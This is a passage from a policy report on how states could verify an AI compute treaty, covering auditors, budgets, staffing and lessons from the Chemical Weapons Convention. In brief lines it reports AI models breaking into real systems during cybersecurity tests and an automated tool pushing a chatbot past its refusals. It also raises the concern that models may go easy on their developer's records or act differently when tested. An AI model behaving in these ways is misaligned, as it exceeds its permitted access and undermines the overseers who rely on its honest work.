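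The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these persuaded the reviewers that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A ministry with only the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. Anthropic also had the right to block or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions, but a government could hardly rely on audits that the audited company is allowed to suppress.

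For the second review, on the risk that AI could automate AI research, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The two reviews covered different risks, so they don't show how much the extra access changed the result. The second review's terms are the better model for a government, because readers can at least learn that information was withheld.

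Even preparing for an outside review can expose mistakes. In July, after searching about 141,000 records of model activity, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff assembling material for METR's review later found records the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

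A company may also change the document under review in response to an auditor's draft. When METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report in May, it published its original review, an updated one that anticipated changes to the report, and an account of how the two reviews differed. A treaty could require auditors to do the same, so that officials receiving the final version would know what had changed.

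### Standards and licenses for auditors

Officials need a way to tell a light review from a thorough one. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who founded the auditing research institute AVERI, and many coauthors proposed four "AI assurance levels" for audits of frontier developers. The lowest level is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A treaty between rivals would need something close to the highest level, which nobody can provide yet. In the meantime, if auditors printed the level on the first page of each report, non-specialists could at least judge how far to rely on its conclusion.

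The government could also license the auditors. The American nonprofit Fathom promotes a system of "independent verification organizations," private bodies that a state would license to check AI companies against goals set by the government. Companies that passed would gain some protection in lawsuits. This would let a government with few experts of its own set the goals and leave the technical methods to specialists. But Gujarat's auditors were licensed too, and they still competed to be lenient. A license would probably help more if the government also assigned the verifiers or rechecked their work.

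### How shipping uses private inspectors

The shipping industry has long relied on this kind of delegation. Classification societies began in the 18th century, when London insurers wanted to know which ships were sound. They now write technical rules for hulls and machinery and inspect ships against them. Many countries that register ships also authorize them to carry out the safety and pollution inspections that treaties require and to issue the certificates. This helps explain how the Marshall Islands, with about 40,000 inhabitants, can run one of the world's three largest ship registers.

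The shipowner chooses and pays the society, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors, and could once escape an expensive repair by switching to another society. Under an agreement among the leading societies, the old society now gives the new one its list of outstanding repairs, and the new one must make sure that the owner completes any that are overdue. AI auditors could adopt the same rule, so that a developer couldn't avoid dealing with an unfavorable finding by switching auditors.

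Port inspectors provide a further check because they can board foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. Port authorities in Europe and the North Atlantic publish how each classification society's ships perform in these inspections, so a flag state with few inspectors can learn which societies are careless. An AI treaty would have to create such a check, because a data center stays in one country and other governments have no routine chance to inspect it.

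Private certificates have sometimes failed badly. The tanker *Erika*, which flew Malta's flag and had a valid certificate from the Italian society RINA, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999. French courts later convicted RINA along with the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total. After the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had classified the ship, and lost in the American courts. A government therefore can't count on recovering its losses from a careless inspector. The flag state also remains responsible under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, which requires it to "fully guarantee" the inspections even when a private society carries them out.

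| | Who chooses | Who pays | Who rechecks | What officials get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | No routine recheck in the law | A redacted report |
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory | The regulator, very little | The full report |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund, at a fixed rate | Engineering colleges, 20% of readings | The full report |
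| Ship classification | Shipowner, from societies the flag state accepts | Shipowner | Flag state and port inspectors | Certificates and inspection records |

### What a state has to keep for itself

A government that delegates most of the work still needs the power to demand the underlying records from both the provider and the auditor. If Malaysia receives only a certificate that the Toronto run used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, it can't discover that the invoice implies three times as much compute. The law should also set how long companies must keep the records, because a treaty body may raise a question years later.

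The authority needs to spot-check auditors' work itself or hire a second firm to do so. If it repeats a random fifth of all audits, an auditor that falsifies one report has a 20% chance of having it rechecked, but one that falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked, because 0.8^10 is about 0.11. The recheck must also be good enough to expose the false report. The authority could check cloud providers in the same way, by picking a few large customers each year and comparing the provider's reports about them with the provider's invoices and power records.

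The authority must be able to dismiss an auditor, and the threat of dismissal is credible only if another auditor is available. A small country may have one competent firm, or none. It could accept auditors licensed by its neighbors, and the governments could agree that a firm dismissed by one of them loses its license with all of them. A government with a single large cloud provider also can't easily threaten to close it down, because it has no ready replacement for it, so fines and personal liability for managers may be more useful.

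Finally, the government needs someone who can evaluate the report. This person doesn't need to know how to train a model, but should notice when the scheduler recorded chips as idle while the data hall kept drawing 13 MW, or when an auditor relied entirely on interviews with the developer's managers. In Gujarat, bad reports made the regulator distrust the audits so much that it mostly reviewed them as a formality, which gave the auditors even less reason to be accurate.

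The main objection to delegation is that it can hide how little a government can do itself. Malaysia could file a complete report on time, with figures from the operator and a certificate from an auditor, even if no official understood either. Other governments would treat the report as Malaysia's own work until something went wrong. Delegation could also become permanent, because a ministry that never handles the records has no chance to learn how.

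Supporters can reply that many governments could not do the work alone, so the alternative would be years without monitoring. This is a strong argument for using private companies but a weaker one for leaving them unsupervised. The Marshall Islands' fleet suggests that even a very small state can benefit from using them. Heim and colleagues want providers to do much more, but still expect that governments would need additional capacity for investigations and spot checks. A treaty body could expose the remaining weakness by requiring each country to state in its national return who produced each figure and whether a government official had checked it.

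## Staffing and paying for a national authority

A ministry needs people who understand the records, whether it monitors data centers itself or checks the work of cloud providers and auditors. Most governments already employ some people who do, though rarely in the same office.

| Skill | What it is for | Who may already have it | How scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys and registers | Site numbers, returns, missing reports | Statistics office | Common |
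| Trade records | Imports, exports, declared values | Customs | Common, but few officers would recognize an AI server |
| Power and cooling engineering | Judging a site's real capacity | Energy regulator, electricity companies | Fairly common |
| Forensic accounting | Invoices, front companies | Tax office | Fairly common |
| Law | Inspection powers, confidentiality, fines | Competition and data-protection authorities | Common, though few know AI |
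| AI chips and their supply chain | The chip account, server inspections | University supercomputing centers | Scarce |
| Machine learning | Training logs, FLOP estimates, model tests | Very few ministries | Very scarce |
| Computer security | Electronic chip checks, sealed logs | Cybersecurity agency, armed forces | Scarce, and other agencies want the same people |

A country could borrow staff from its statistics office and customs to start its list of data centers and much of its record of AI chips. Auditing training runs is harder to staff. A statistician would notice a power figure that is a thousand times too high, but probably couldn't say whether 29% utilization is believable for a large training run.

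The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes ten kinds of technology specialist that one AI regulator wants, including experts in model testing, auditing and security. Only one of the ten deals mainly with AI chips, data-center infrastructure and the hardware supply chain, which would be central to a treaty on compute.

### What existing bodies have

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Main work |
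|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million (about $88 million) | Testing models, research |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Small, with no permanent leader | $10 million | Testing models, standards |
| EU AI Office | More than 140, of whom 71 work in its two enforcement units | Part of the European Commission's budget | Enforcing the AI Act |
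| US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), enforcement unit | 299 positions | $122 million | Policing exports |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has no regulatory power and that its researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models. Its staff don't audit training runs now, though they could probably learn to do so faster than anyone else in government.

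The government recently renamed the American center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that a new director lasted only days in April and the next one resigned within months. The center has also stopped publishing its research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a loan from a government technology fund brings the center's 2026 funding to about $15 million, and argues that the center needs $84 million a year. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), plans to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. More money would help with hiring, but it wouldn't by itself fix the turnover among directors.

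The EU's AI Office has grown quickly. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, counted about 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. By 2026 the total had passed 140, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two enforcement units have 71 people and expect about 40 more in 2027. That would bring the two units to about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

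The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the nearest thing to a chip inspectorate. Its head, Kessler, told Congress that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the enforcement unit should be orders of magnitude larger (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). BIS has 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad and wants 65. For fiscal year 2026, it requested $303 million for the whole agency (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025), but Congress approved $235 million. It has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027 (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). The Government Accountability Office found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, although its funded positions had risen from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024.

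Smaller programs have started with much less money. Singapore founded its Digital Trust Centre in 2022 with S$50 million (about $36 million) and made it the country's AI safety institute two years later. India's national AI mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024, set aside about 20 crore rupees ($2.5 million) of its more than 10,000 crore for safe and trusted AI. Both sums were for several years of work, and neither was meant to pay for inspectors.

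### Competing with AI companies for staff

Most offers at the UK's AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* shows that ordinary civil service pay makes up only £74,605 of the top rate, and a technical allowance nearly doubles it. The institute also pays a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base salary. A ministry without such an allowance would have to recruit engineers at roughly half the British rate.

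Even the full British salary, at most about $195,000, is low for the field. The Star reports that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some accept the lower pay because they believe in the work, and some call the job a "tour of duty," which suggests that they don't expect to stay. The institute can also offer staff early access to unreleased models, which a small host state probably can't offer.

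Security rules make the pool smaller still. British clearance normally requires five years' residence. The European Commission's posts are open only to EU citizens, on one-year contracts that it can extend to six years in total. Recruits can also have conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who cofounded the UK institute, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. In a small country, the only people who know the local AI data centers may work for their operators.

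### How Europe did with a binding deadline

A government has to decide which office is in charge before it can hire anyone. The EU's AI Act required each of the 27 member states to name two kinds of authority by August 2, 2025, a year after the act entered into force. Market surveillance authorities police AI products, and notifying authorities oversee the private bodies that certify those products.

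*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that most EU member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the official list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries by March 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the act, counted nine countries that had named both authorities by June 17, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Another 12 had made partial progress, and six had named neither.

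Germany was among those that missed it. Technology's Legal Edge describes a draft law that gives the main role to the Federal Network Agency but leaves some sectors to other regulators, such as the financial supervisor. The ministry had to consult the federal states and industry associations before the bill could go to parliament.

This is discouraging for a treaty, because naming an office costs almost nothing and these are mostly rich countries with experienced civil services. Lack of urgency may explain part of the delay, though. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of the act's main obligations to as late as December 2027, so a government could expect little harm from being late. Countries might act faster under a treaty that other governments thought vital. But the European counts cover only whether countries have named an authority, which they can do without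 giving it any staff. The MIRI draft's 120 days for finding every small cluster look very optimistic by comparison.

### A budget for 40 data centers

Suppose a country has 40 reportable data centers, two of which are AI-scale sites with 10,000 H100s each. The figures here are assumptions unless a source is named.

Inspectors visit 19 of the 38 smaller sites each year and check five suspected sites that are not on the register. Each visit takes 10 person-days, because two inspectors each spend two days at the site and three preparing and writing up. Inspectors visit each AI-scale site four times a year. Each of these visits takes 40 person-days, because four inspectors each spend five days at the site and five in the office.

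inspection days = 24 × 10 + 8 × 40 = 560

Five days at an AI-scale site should be enough to check a sample of servers. Checking 150 servers at ten minutes each takes 25 hours, so two pairs of inspectors could finish in about two days and spend the remaining time on records and interviews.

If an inspector has 180 days a year for this work after leave and training, the authority needs 3.1 inspectors, or four in practice. Britain's factory inspectorate also began with four, in 1833, to cover thousands of mills, which the UK's AI minister called insufficient (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

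The authority also audits one training run at each AI-scale visit. If each audit takes 90 days of engineers' time, eight audits take 720 days, which is work for four engineers who know machine learning and AI hardware. Two security engineers bring the number of scarce specialists to six. The other 14 staff are the four inspectors, two analysts for the register, one analyst for the chip account, two lawyers, a forensic accountant, and four managers and support staff.

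| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Six scarce specialists | $350,000 each, including overheads | $2.10 million |
| Fourteen other staff | $100,000 each, including overheads | $1.40 million |
| Secure offices, register software, storage | Fixed sum | $1.00 million |
| Rented chips for repeating parts of training runs | Eight audits, each with 100 chips for ten days at $2 per chip-hour | $0.38 million |
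| Outside experts | 10% of staff costs | $0.35 million |
| Travel and equipment | 32 visits at $5,000 | $0.16 million |
| Security clearance | $5,000 per person every five years | $0.02 million |
| Total | | $5.4 million |

The $350,000 comes from the Institute for Progress, whose estimate for the American center adds overheads to a salary of $195,200. Kessler's request for 38 engineers and technical experts works out at about $308,000 each, so the figure seems reasonable for the United States. It may be too high for a country with lower wages, unless the specialists there can take jobs abroad. The total could also be too low, because the BIS enforcement unit costs about $408,000 per position, and at that rate 20 people would cost $8.2 million.

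Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Scarce specialists cost twice as much | $7.7 million |
| Four AI-scale sites instead of two | $7.5 million |
| All other staff cost twice as much | $7.0 million |
| Offices, software and storage cost twice as much | $6.4 million |
| Inspectors visit every site twice as often | $5.9 million |
| 76 smaller data centers instead of 38 | $5.8 million |

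The cost of specialists affects the total cost most. The number of AI-scale sites has almost as much effect, mainly because more sites require more audits and more engineers. Doubling the number of ordinary data centers barely changes the total, since staff on ordinary salaries can handle them. Clearance adds almost nothing to the total, although waiting for it could delay hiring.

A country that hosts such sites can afford $5.4 million, which is about $270 a year for each of the 20,000 AI chips. Renting out one chip for a year at $2 an hour brings in $17,520, so a fee of about 1.5% of that income would pay for the whole authority. New York already plans to make developers share the cost of its registration office. Fines would be a less steady source of money. BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and one recent settlement was worth $252 million.

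Even with a large budget, a country may still be unable to hire enough engineers. If it can hire only two of the four it needs, it can do four audits a year instead of eight. Sharing specialists with neighboring countries would help, and software might too.

### Could AI tools replace scarce staff?

The answer depends on what the staff would be reading. In this example, the filings come to 2,000 pages (40 returns of 50 pages each), which one analyst could read in about four weeks. Simple rules would also catch many errors without AI, including some of the impossible entries in Europe's first round of reporting.

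Searching satellite images is a better use for AI, because no analyst can look closely at every large building in a country. An analyst would still have to check the buildings that the software flags. If it examined 100,000 buildings to find perhaps ten missing data centers, and wrongly flagged 1% of the buildings, it would produce 1,000 false leads. At half an hour each, one analyst would need about three months to dismiss them, which is much quicker than examining all 100,000 buildings.

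People most need help with logs. If each chip produces one record a minute, a 10,000-chip site produces 14.4 million records a day. Ordinary software can add up the utilization. A language model might read the training code, compare it with the developer's declaration and suggest questions for the engineers.

The evidence that this would work is mostly indirect. Studies of job-classifying software have relied mostly on researchers' own jobs. The Star describes an algorithm used at the UK institute that sent thousands of prompts to a chatbot until the chatbot gave instructions it had first refused to give. This let four experts do far more testing than they could have done by hand, but they still had to choose the target and judge the answer. The institute encourages applicants to use AI coding agents and has early access to several frontier models. It is still hiring, which suggests that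 the tools supplement its experts' work more than they replace it, though its growing workload could also explain the hiring.

If AI tools halved the engineers' time per audit, the authority in the example would need two fewer engineers and its budget would fall to about $4.6 million, not counting the cost of the tools. It would still need people to enter buildings, open racks, interview staff, and defend its findings if an operator challenged them in court.

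The strongest AI tools come from the companies the authority would monitor. A developer's model might treat that developer's records leniently, whether or not anyone intended it to. The UK institute is already studying whether models recognize tests and change their behavior. Confidentiality is also a problem, because operators would object if a ministry sent their logs to a model run by a competitor. Access can also end suddenly, as it did when Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June.

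Governments can also become financially dependent on AI companies. HM Treasury says Britain's planned AI biosecurity lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such credits may be a good deal for a research lab, but an inspectorate that accepted them would depend on the companies it inspects for part of its capacity.

An authority can reduce these risks by running a model with public weights on its own machines, which keeps the logs in the building and prevents a supplier from cutting off its access. Such a model will usually be weaker than the best commercial ones. The authority can also give the same records to models from two different developers and have a person check the records on which they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers train on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's outputs, so both models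 may miss the same thing.

Planting errors is a more direct test. Staff could add 60 false entries to old logs and count how many the tool finds. A tool that misses 5% of such errors would find all 60 only about 5% of the time, because 0.95^60 is about 0.05. Finding all 60 would therefore be good evidence that the tool misses fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. It would be little evidence of how well the tool catches tricks that nobody thought to plant, and thinking of those takes someone who knows how a developer could hide a training run.

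## Passing laws and setting up authorities: the record of the Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments have had to build this kind of authority before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states, bans chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients are ordinary industrial chemicals that private companies make and trade, so each government had to pass a law and set up an office to find out what its companies were doing. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, has tracked how many governments did so. Its records are probably the best available guide to how quickly ordinary governments would prepare for an AI treaty.

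### What Article VII requires

Article VII of the convention requires each member state to forbid everyone on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and to back this with criminal penalties. The penalties must also cover the state's citizens abroad. Each member must name a national authority as the contact point for the OPCW and other governments, and must tell the OPCW what laws it has passed. VERTIC, a nonprofit that helps governments with such laws, explains in its guide *National Implementation Measures* that Article VI also requires each member to make sure that people make, trade and use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes. To do that, a government has to oversee companies.

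In 2013 the members agreed on seven "initial measures," the minimum for a country that has no chemical plants to declare. The figures in the table come from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The last column lists what a similar AI law might contain.

| Initial measure | States reporting it in full, July 2025 | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the treaty's terms | 139–148, depending on the term | Legal meanings of "AI chip," "data center" and "training run" |
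| Controls on listed chemicals, with reports of imports and exports | 133–136 for the reports | A chip register, with reports of imports and exports |
| Prohibited activities | 153 | A ban on undeclared or oversized training runs |
| Penalties | 150 | Fines and prison terms |
| Penalties that cover citizens abroad | 132 | Penalties for developers who rent chips abroad |
| Power to issue detailed regulations | 142 | Power to change thresholds without a new law |
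| A national authority | 192 | The same |

The convention's rule on conduct abroad covers only individuals. An AI treaty would have to cover companies as well, or a Canadian company could train a forbidden model on rented chips in Malaysia without breaking Canadian law.

Countries with chemical plants must also have rules that license production of the most dangerous chemicals, protect trade secrets, let OPCW inspectors in and make companies declare their plants. In July 2025, 118 states reported full powers of access for inspectors, while 153 reported a full ban on chemical weapons. Some of the others have no plants to inspect. But a country that passed only the ban in an AI treaty could end up in the position Malaysia was in in November 2026, when a minister couldn't see which law to use against a suspect company.

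### A year at the British authority

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes the work of Britain's national authority, an office within the department. Under the 1996 act, companies, universities and individuals that handle certain toxic chemicals must answer the authority's questions and admit OPCW inspectors. The authority deals with about 350 organizations a year.

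The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. It also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of those plants could switch to making more dangerous ones. The usual threshold is 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

| Category | British organizations declaring in 2025 | OPCW inspections in Britain | OPCW industry inspections worldwide |
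|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: nerve and blister agents, with very few peaceful uses | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Schedule 2: more peaceful uses, usually in modest amounts | 9 | 0 | 49 |
| Schedule 3: often made in bulk for industry | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals above the threshold | 66 | 3 | 130 |

Another 253 organizations reported smaller amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, which the authority combined into national totals.

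Organizations in Britain enter their figures in a secure online database, and the national authority sends the country's declaration to the OPCW over an encrypted system. The declaration of the previous year's activities is due by March 31, and in 2025 Britain sent it on March 18. Plans for the coming year are due in the fall, and Britain sent those in August and September. The authority also licensed 11 organizations to hold Schedule 1 chemicals for medicine or research, and two of them may also produce the chemicals. Britain as a whole may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals. The authority gave the OPCW advance notice of one import of them.

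When OPCW inspectors visit a site, the host government escorts them while they check whether the site matches its declaration. Britain had five inspections in 2025, including one at a military site that stores and destroys old chemical weapons. At one plant, the inspectors also took samples for analysis. None of the five inspections left an unresolved issue.

Inspectors rarely visit most chemical plants. Over the past decade, the OPCW has inspected an average of four British makers of other organic chemicals a year. Sixty-six of them file declarations, so a typical one would be inspected about once every 16 years. That may be acceptable for a plant whose reactors and pipes change slowly, but a data center could replace all its servers several times between visits.

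### How long the laws have taken

In 2003, six years after the treaty entered into force, about 60% of the members had told the OPCW something about their laws, and only about a third said their laws covered all the key areas. That October the members adopted an action plan to speed up progress.

They replaced the criteria in 2013 because they considered the old ones obsolete and ineffective. The 2003 share is therefore only roughly comparable with later ones. The latest figures come from a March report by the OPCW (2026).

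| | 2013 | July 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All initial measures | 107 | 128 | 130 | 131 |
| Some initial measures | 35 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| No law reported | 47 | 29 | 27 | 26 |
| Members counted | 189 | 193 | 193 | 193 |

Members of the convention found it much easier to name a national authority than to pass laws. By July 2025 every member except Somalia had an authority, while 166 had some legislation and 130 had all seven measures.

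Between 2013 and 2024, the number of members with all seven measures rose by 21, or just under two a year. If that pace continued, the remaining 62 would all have them by about 2058.

Even the gain of two countries in the year to July 2025 may not reflect new laws. The OPCW reclassified the Philippines and Samoa after reviewing their latest answers and their existing legal frameworks, so it may just have learned more about old laws. The Marshall Islands probably brought the total to 131 when it adopted its law in September 2025, 21 years after joining the treaty.

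### How far to trust the count

These figures depend on what governments report about themselves. In 2025, 136 members answered the OPCW's yearly request for an update, including only nine of the 27 with no reported law. When a government doesn't reply, the OPCW generally leaves its status unchanged, so Kiribati and Niue count as having all seven measures based on information last updated in 2010.

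The OPCW can check some of the answers, because 159 members have sent it the text of at least some of their laws. It has found that some countries now report less complete legislation than they did in earlier years. The number reporting full rules for the first declaration of chemical plants fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025, more likely because countries corrected their answers than because they repealed laws. The OPCW partly blames poor record-keeping. Some authorities still don't have a full overview of their own country's laws, because other ministries don't tell them about changes.

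Annual declarations are a better test of whether an office works, because the office has to collect data from companies and submit it by a fixed date. By March 2026, a year after the deadline, 90 countries had declared their chemical activities for 2024, 21 of them late, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

Comparing that list with the OPCW's list of laws gives some evidence that legislation matters.

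| Law in July 2025 | Countries declaring activities for 2024 | Late |
|---|---|---|
| All initial measures | 77 | 15 (19%) |
| Some or none | 13 | 6 (46%) |

Thirteen countries is a small group, and well-run governments tend both to pass their laws and to meet their deadlines. The delays also varied widely, with Belgium one day late and Kuwait a year late. Denmark has all seven measures but was 16 days late for 2024 and missed the next deadline too. Kenya had reported no implementing law but filed on time in both years, perhaps because its companies cooperated or older laws were enough.

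Another 11 countries declared that they had nothing to report for 2024, and the remaining 92 members filed no declaration. Most of those 92 probably have no plants above the thresholds, but other governments can't tell that from a missing declaration. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by requiring a declaration from every member, even those with nothing to report.

More laws haven't yet led more countries to file their declarations on time. By the March 2026 deadline, 72 countries had filed for 2025, four fewer than met the deadline the year before.

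### Why the last countries are slow

In July 2025, 63 members still lacked at least one of the seven measures. They included 27 of the 52 members in Africa, 18 of the 56 in Asia and 15 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

Of the 27 states with no reported law, 25 had told the OPCW that they had a draft, although some drafts had been stalled for years. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia had dropped their drafts and planned to start again.

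The OPCW gives several reasons for the delays. Parliaments have more pressing business, ministries fail to coordinate, and newly elected politicians need the treaty explained from the beginning. Officials leave without passing on what they know, which must be especially damaging in a small administration where one person may handle several treaties. Only a few governments say they lack the expertise to write the law.

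Wealth can't fully explain which members have the measures. Andorra, Iceland and San Marino are rich but have only some of the seven, while all 23 Eastern European members, including poorer ones such as Moldova and Albania, have all of them.

A country without a chemical industry also has less reason to hurry, and its parliament may see no point in passing a law, even though smugglers could still move chemicals through its ports. Delegates at an OPCW conference in Namibia in April 2025 practiced answering such doubts in role-play exercises. But at least 13 of the 63 countries declared chemical activities for 2024, so a lack of industry can't explain all the delay.

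An AI treaty would probably meet the same resistance in the many countries without AI data centers, even though smugglers could route chips through those countries.

### What the OPCW's help achieved

The OPCW publishes model laws that governments can adapt, and its lawyers check drafts against the treaty clause by clause. In the year to February 2026 they reviewed drafts from five countries. In Namibia, they then spent a day going through their comments with the officials responsible.

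A mentoring program pairs an experienced national authority with one that wants help, and the two exchange visits. Recent pairs include India and Kenya, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, the United States and Guatemala, and Britain and Ghana. The visits can cover writing the law, running the authority and preparing for inspections.

The OPCW also trains customs officers. A 2025 course in Brisbane taught 29 officials from 12 countries how to stop illegal shipments, including goods passing through a port on the way to another country. A course in Suriname trained 25 people from 11 Caribbean countries who could then teach their colleagues at home. Nuclear and aviation bodies also run support programs.

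The Marshall Islands is the most encouraging case. In July 2025 a delegation including three members of its parliament spent three days at the OPCW's headquarters, where staff answered their remaining questions about the bill. The parliament adopted it two months later. However, the OPCW reserves this program for countries in the final stages of passing a law, so the bill might have passed that year anyway. The visit may have saved months, but it was hardly the reason a 21-year delay ended.

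Guatemala's record is also ambiguous. It exchanged visits with the American authority sometime between August 2024 and July 2025. It submitted its declaration for 2024 six weeks late and met the deadline for 2025. But seven of the 21 countries that were late met the next deadline, including Belgium and Kuwait, so mentoring may have contributed little to Guatemala's improvement.

There is somewhat better evidence that the OPCW's reminders and follow-up questions improved its information. The number of members answering its yearly request rose from 53 in 2014 to 136 in 2025.

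It is harder to establish whether the assistance led to more laws. The number of members with no reported law fell from 47 in 2013 to 26 in March 2026, but some of the countries that passed laws would have done so without help. The OPCW's reports list courses, participants and reviewed drafts, but don't compare countries that received help with similar ones that didn't. An AI treaty body could make that comparison more easily. If ten countries were equally ready for a program with five places, it could choose five by lot and see whether they passed their laws sooner than the other five.

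### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Almost every member of the convention has a national authority, but an authority may have little control over what happens in its country. Syria had one under the Assad government. Since 2014, the OPCW has raised 26 issues with that government's declarations, and only seven have been resolved. The government that took power in December 2024 has set up a new authority and cooperates with inspectors, but says it lacks the resources and expertise to do the job alone.

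In August 2025 chemical weapons experts from Syria's former government told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the new authority to keep them where they were. When inspectors arrived on January 27, 2026, the authority's officials said the cylinders were gone and they didn't know where, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The next day the Syrian authorities said someone had removed the cylinders on December 24 and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Syria is an extreme case after years of civil war, but a civilian office elsewhere could also struggle to make its country's army keep servers in place for an inspection.

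The convention also depends less on national authorities than an AI treaty might, because the OPCW inspects industry itself. It carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though it warns that security problems and travel costs may prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. Even a weak national authority can be useful under this system if it gives the OPCW a list of plants and arranges access for inspectors. An AI treaty without its own inspectorate would need national authorities considerably better than many of those under the convention.

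Chips are easier to track than chemicals in some ways. They come from a few factories and can have serial numbers, whereas companies in dozens of countries make relevant chemicals, which are used up. But it is harder to check what happens inside a data center than inside a chemical plant. An inspector can test a sample from a plant for a banned substance, but a forbidden training run uses the same chips and electricity as a permitted one. Chemicals sold abroad also have to pass through a port, while a foreign developer can download a finished model.

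Sellers of chemicals and of AI chips both need to check their customers, but guidance for chemical sellers has been slow to arrive. In early December 2026 the OPCW launched know-your-customer guidelines to help companies spot suspicious orders, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026). The treaty was by then more than 29 years old. Although the guidelines are only advisory, they took about 21 months to launch after experts agreed on a draft in February 2025.

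A government might act faster if delay had consequences. The convention restricts sales of some listed chemicals to countries outside the treaty, but a member that never passes a law can generally keep buying them. Because so few companies make AI chips, the countries that export them could refuse large shipments to any member without a working authority. This would pressure countries that want data centers, but not those that want neither chips nor a law.

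The most serious problem is probably that AI changes faster than the chemical industry. Britain's list of large organic-chemical makers has halved since 1997, from 132 to 66, so its authority has had fewer of them to monitor. A register of AI chips would grow every year, and its rules would need frequent changes.

The convention's members have been slow to put even one such change into national law. In November 2019 they approved changes to Schedule 1, which took effect in June 2020. Five years later, the changes applied in the national law of 82 members, and another 12 were working to make them apply. The other 99 had not acted or had not told the OPCW if they had. At its recent growth rate, the world's AI computing capacity would increase almost 400-fold in five years.

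Some of the 82 have laws that refer directly to the treaty's list, so a change to the list applies at home without a vote. Countries that copied the list into a statute have to amend the statute each time the list changes. An AI law could likewise refer to thresholds that the treaty body sets and revises. Some parliaments would refuse to let an international body change what counts as a crime in their country, but they might accept automatic updates to reporting duties.

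## Testing a country's capacity and telling inability from unwillingness

Suppose a country joins an AI treaty and files its first list of data centers. A few months later, another government finds an unlisted site with 20,000 H100s. Other members could send experts to help or stop selling the country chips. The right response depends on why the site wasn't listed, and treaty scholars disagree about the most likely reason.

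### Two explanations for a missing data center

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments rarely break treaties on purpose. It attributes many apparent violations to unclear wording, limited capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy or a legal system. Any state can obey a ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only states run such tests. A treaty to cut sulfur dioxide pollution is much harder to carry out, because the government has to change what power companies and drivers do.

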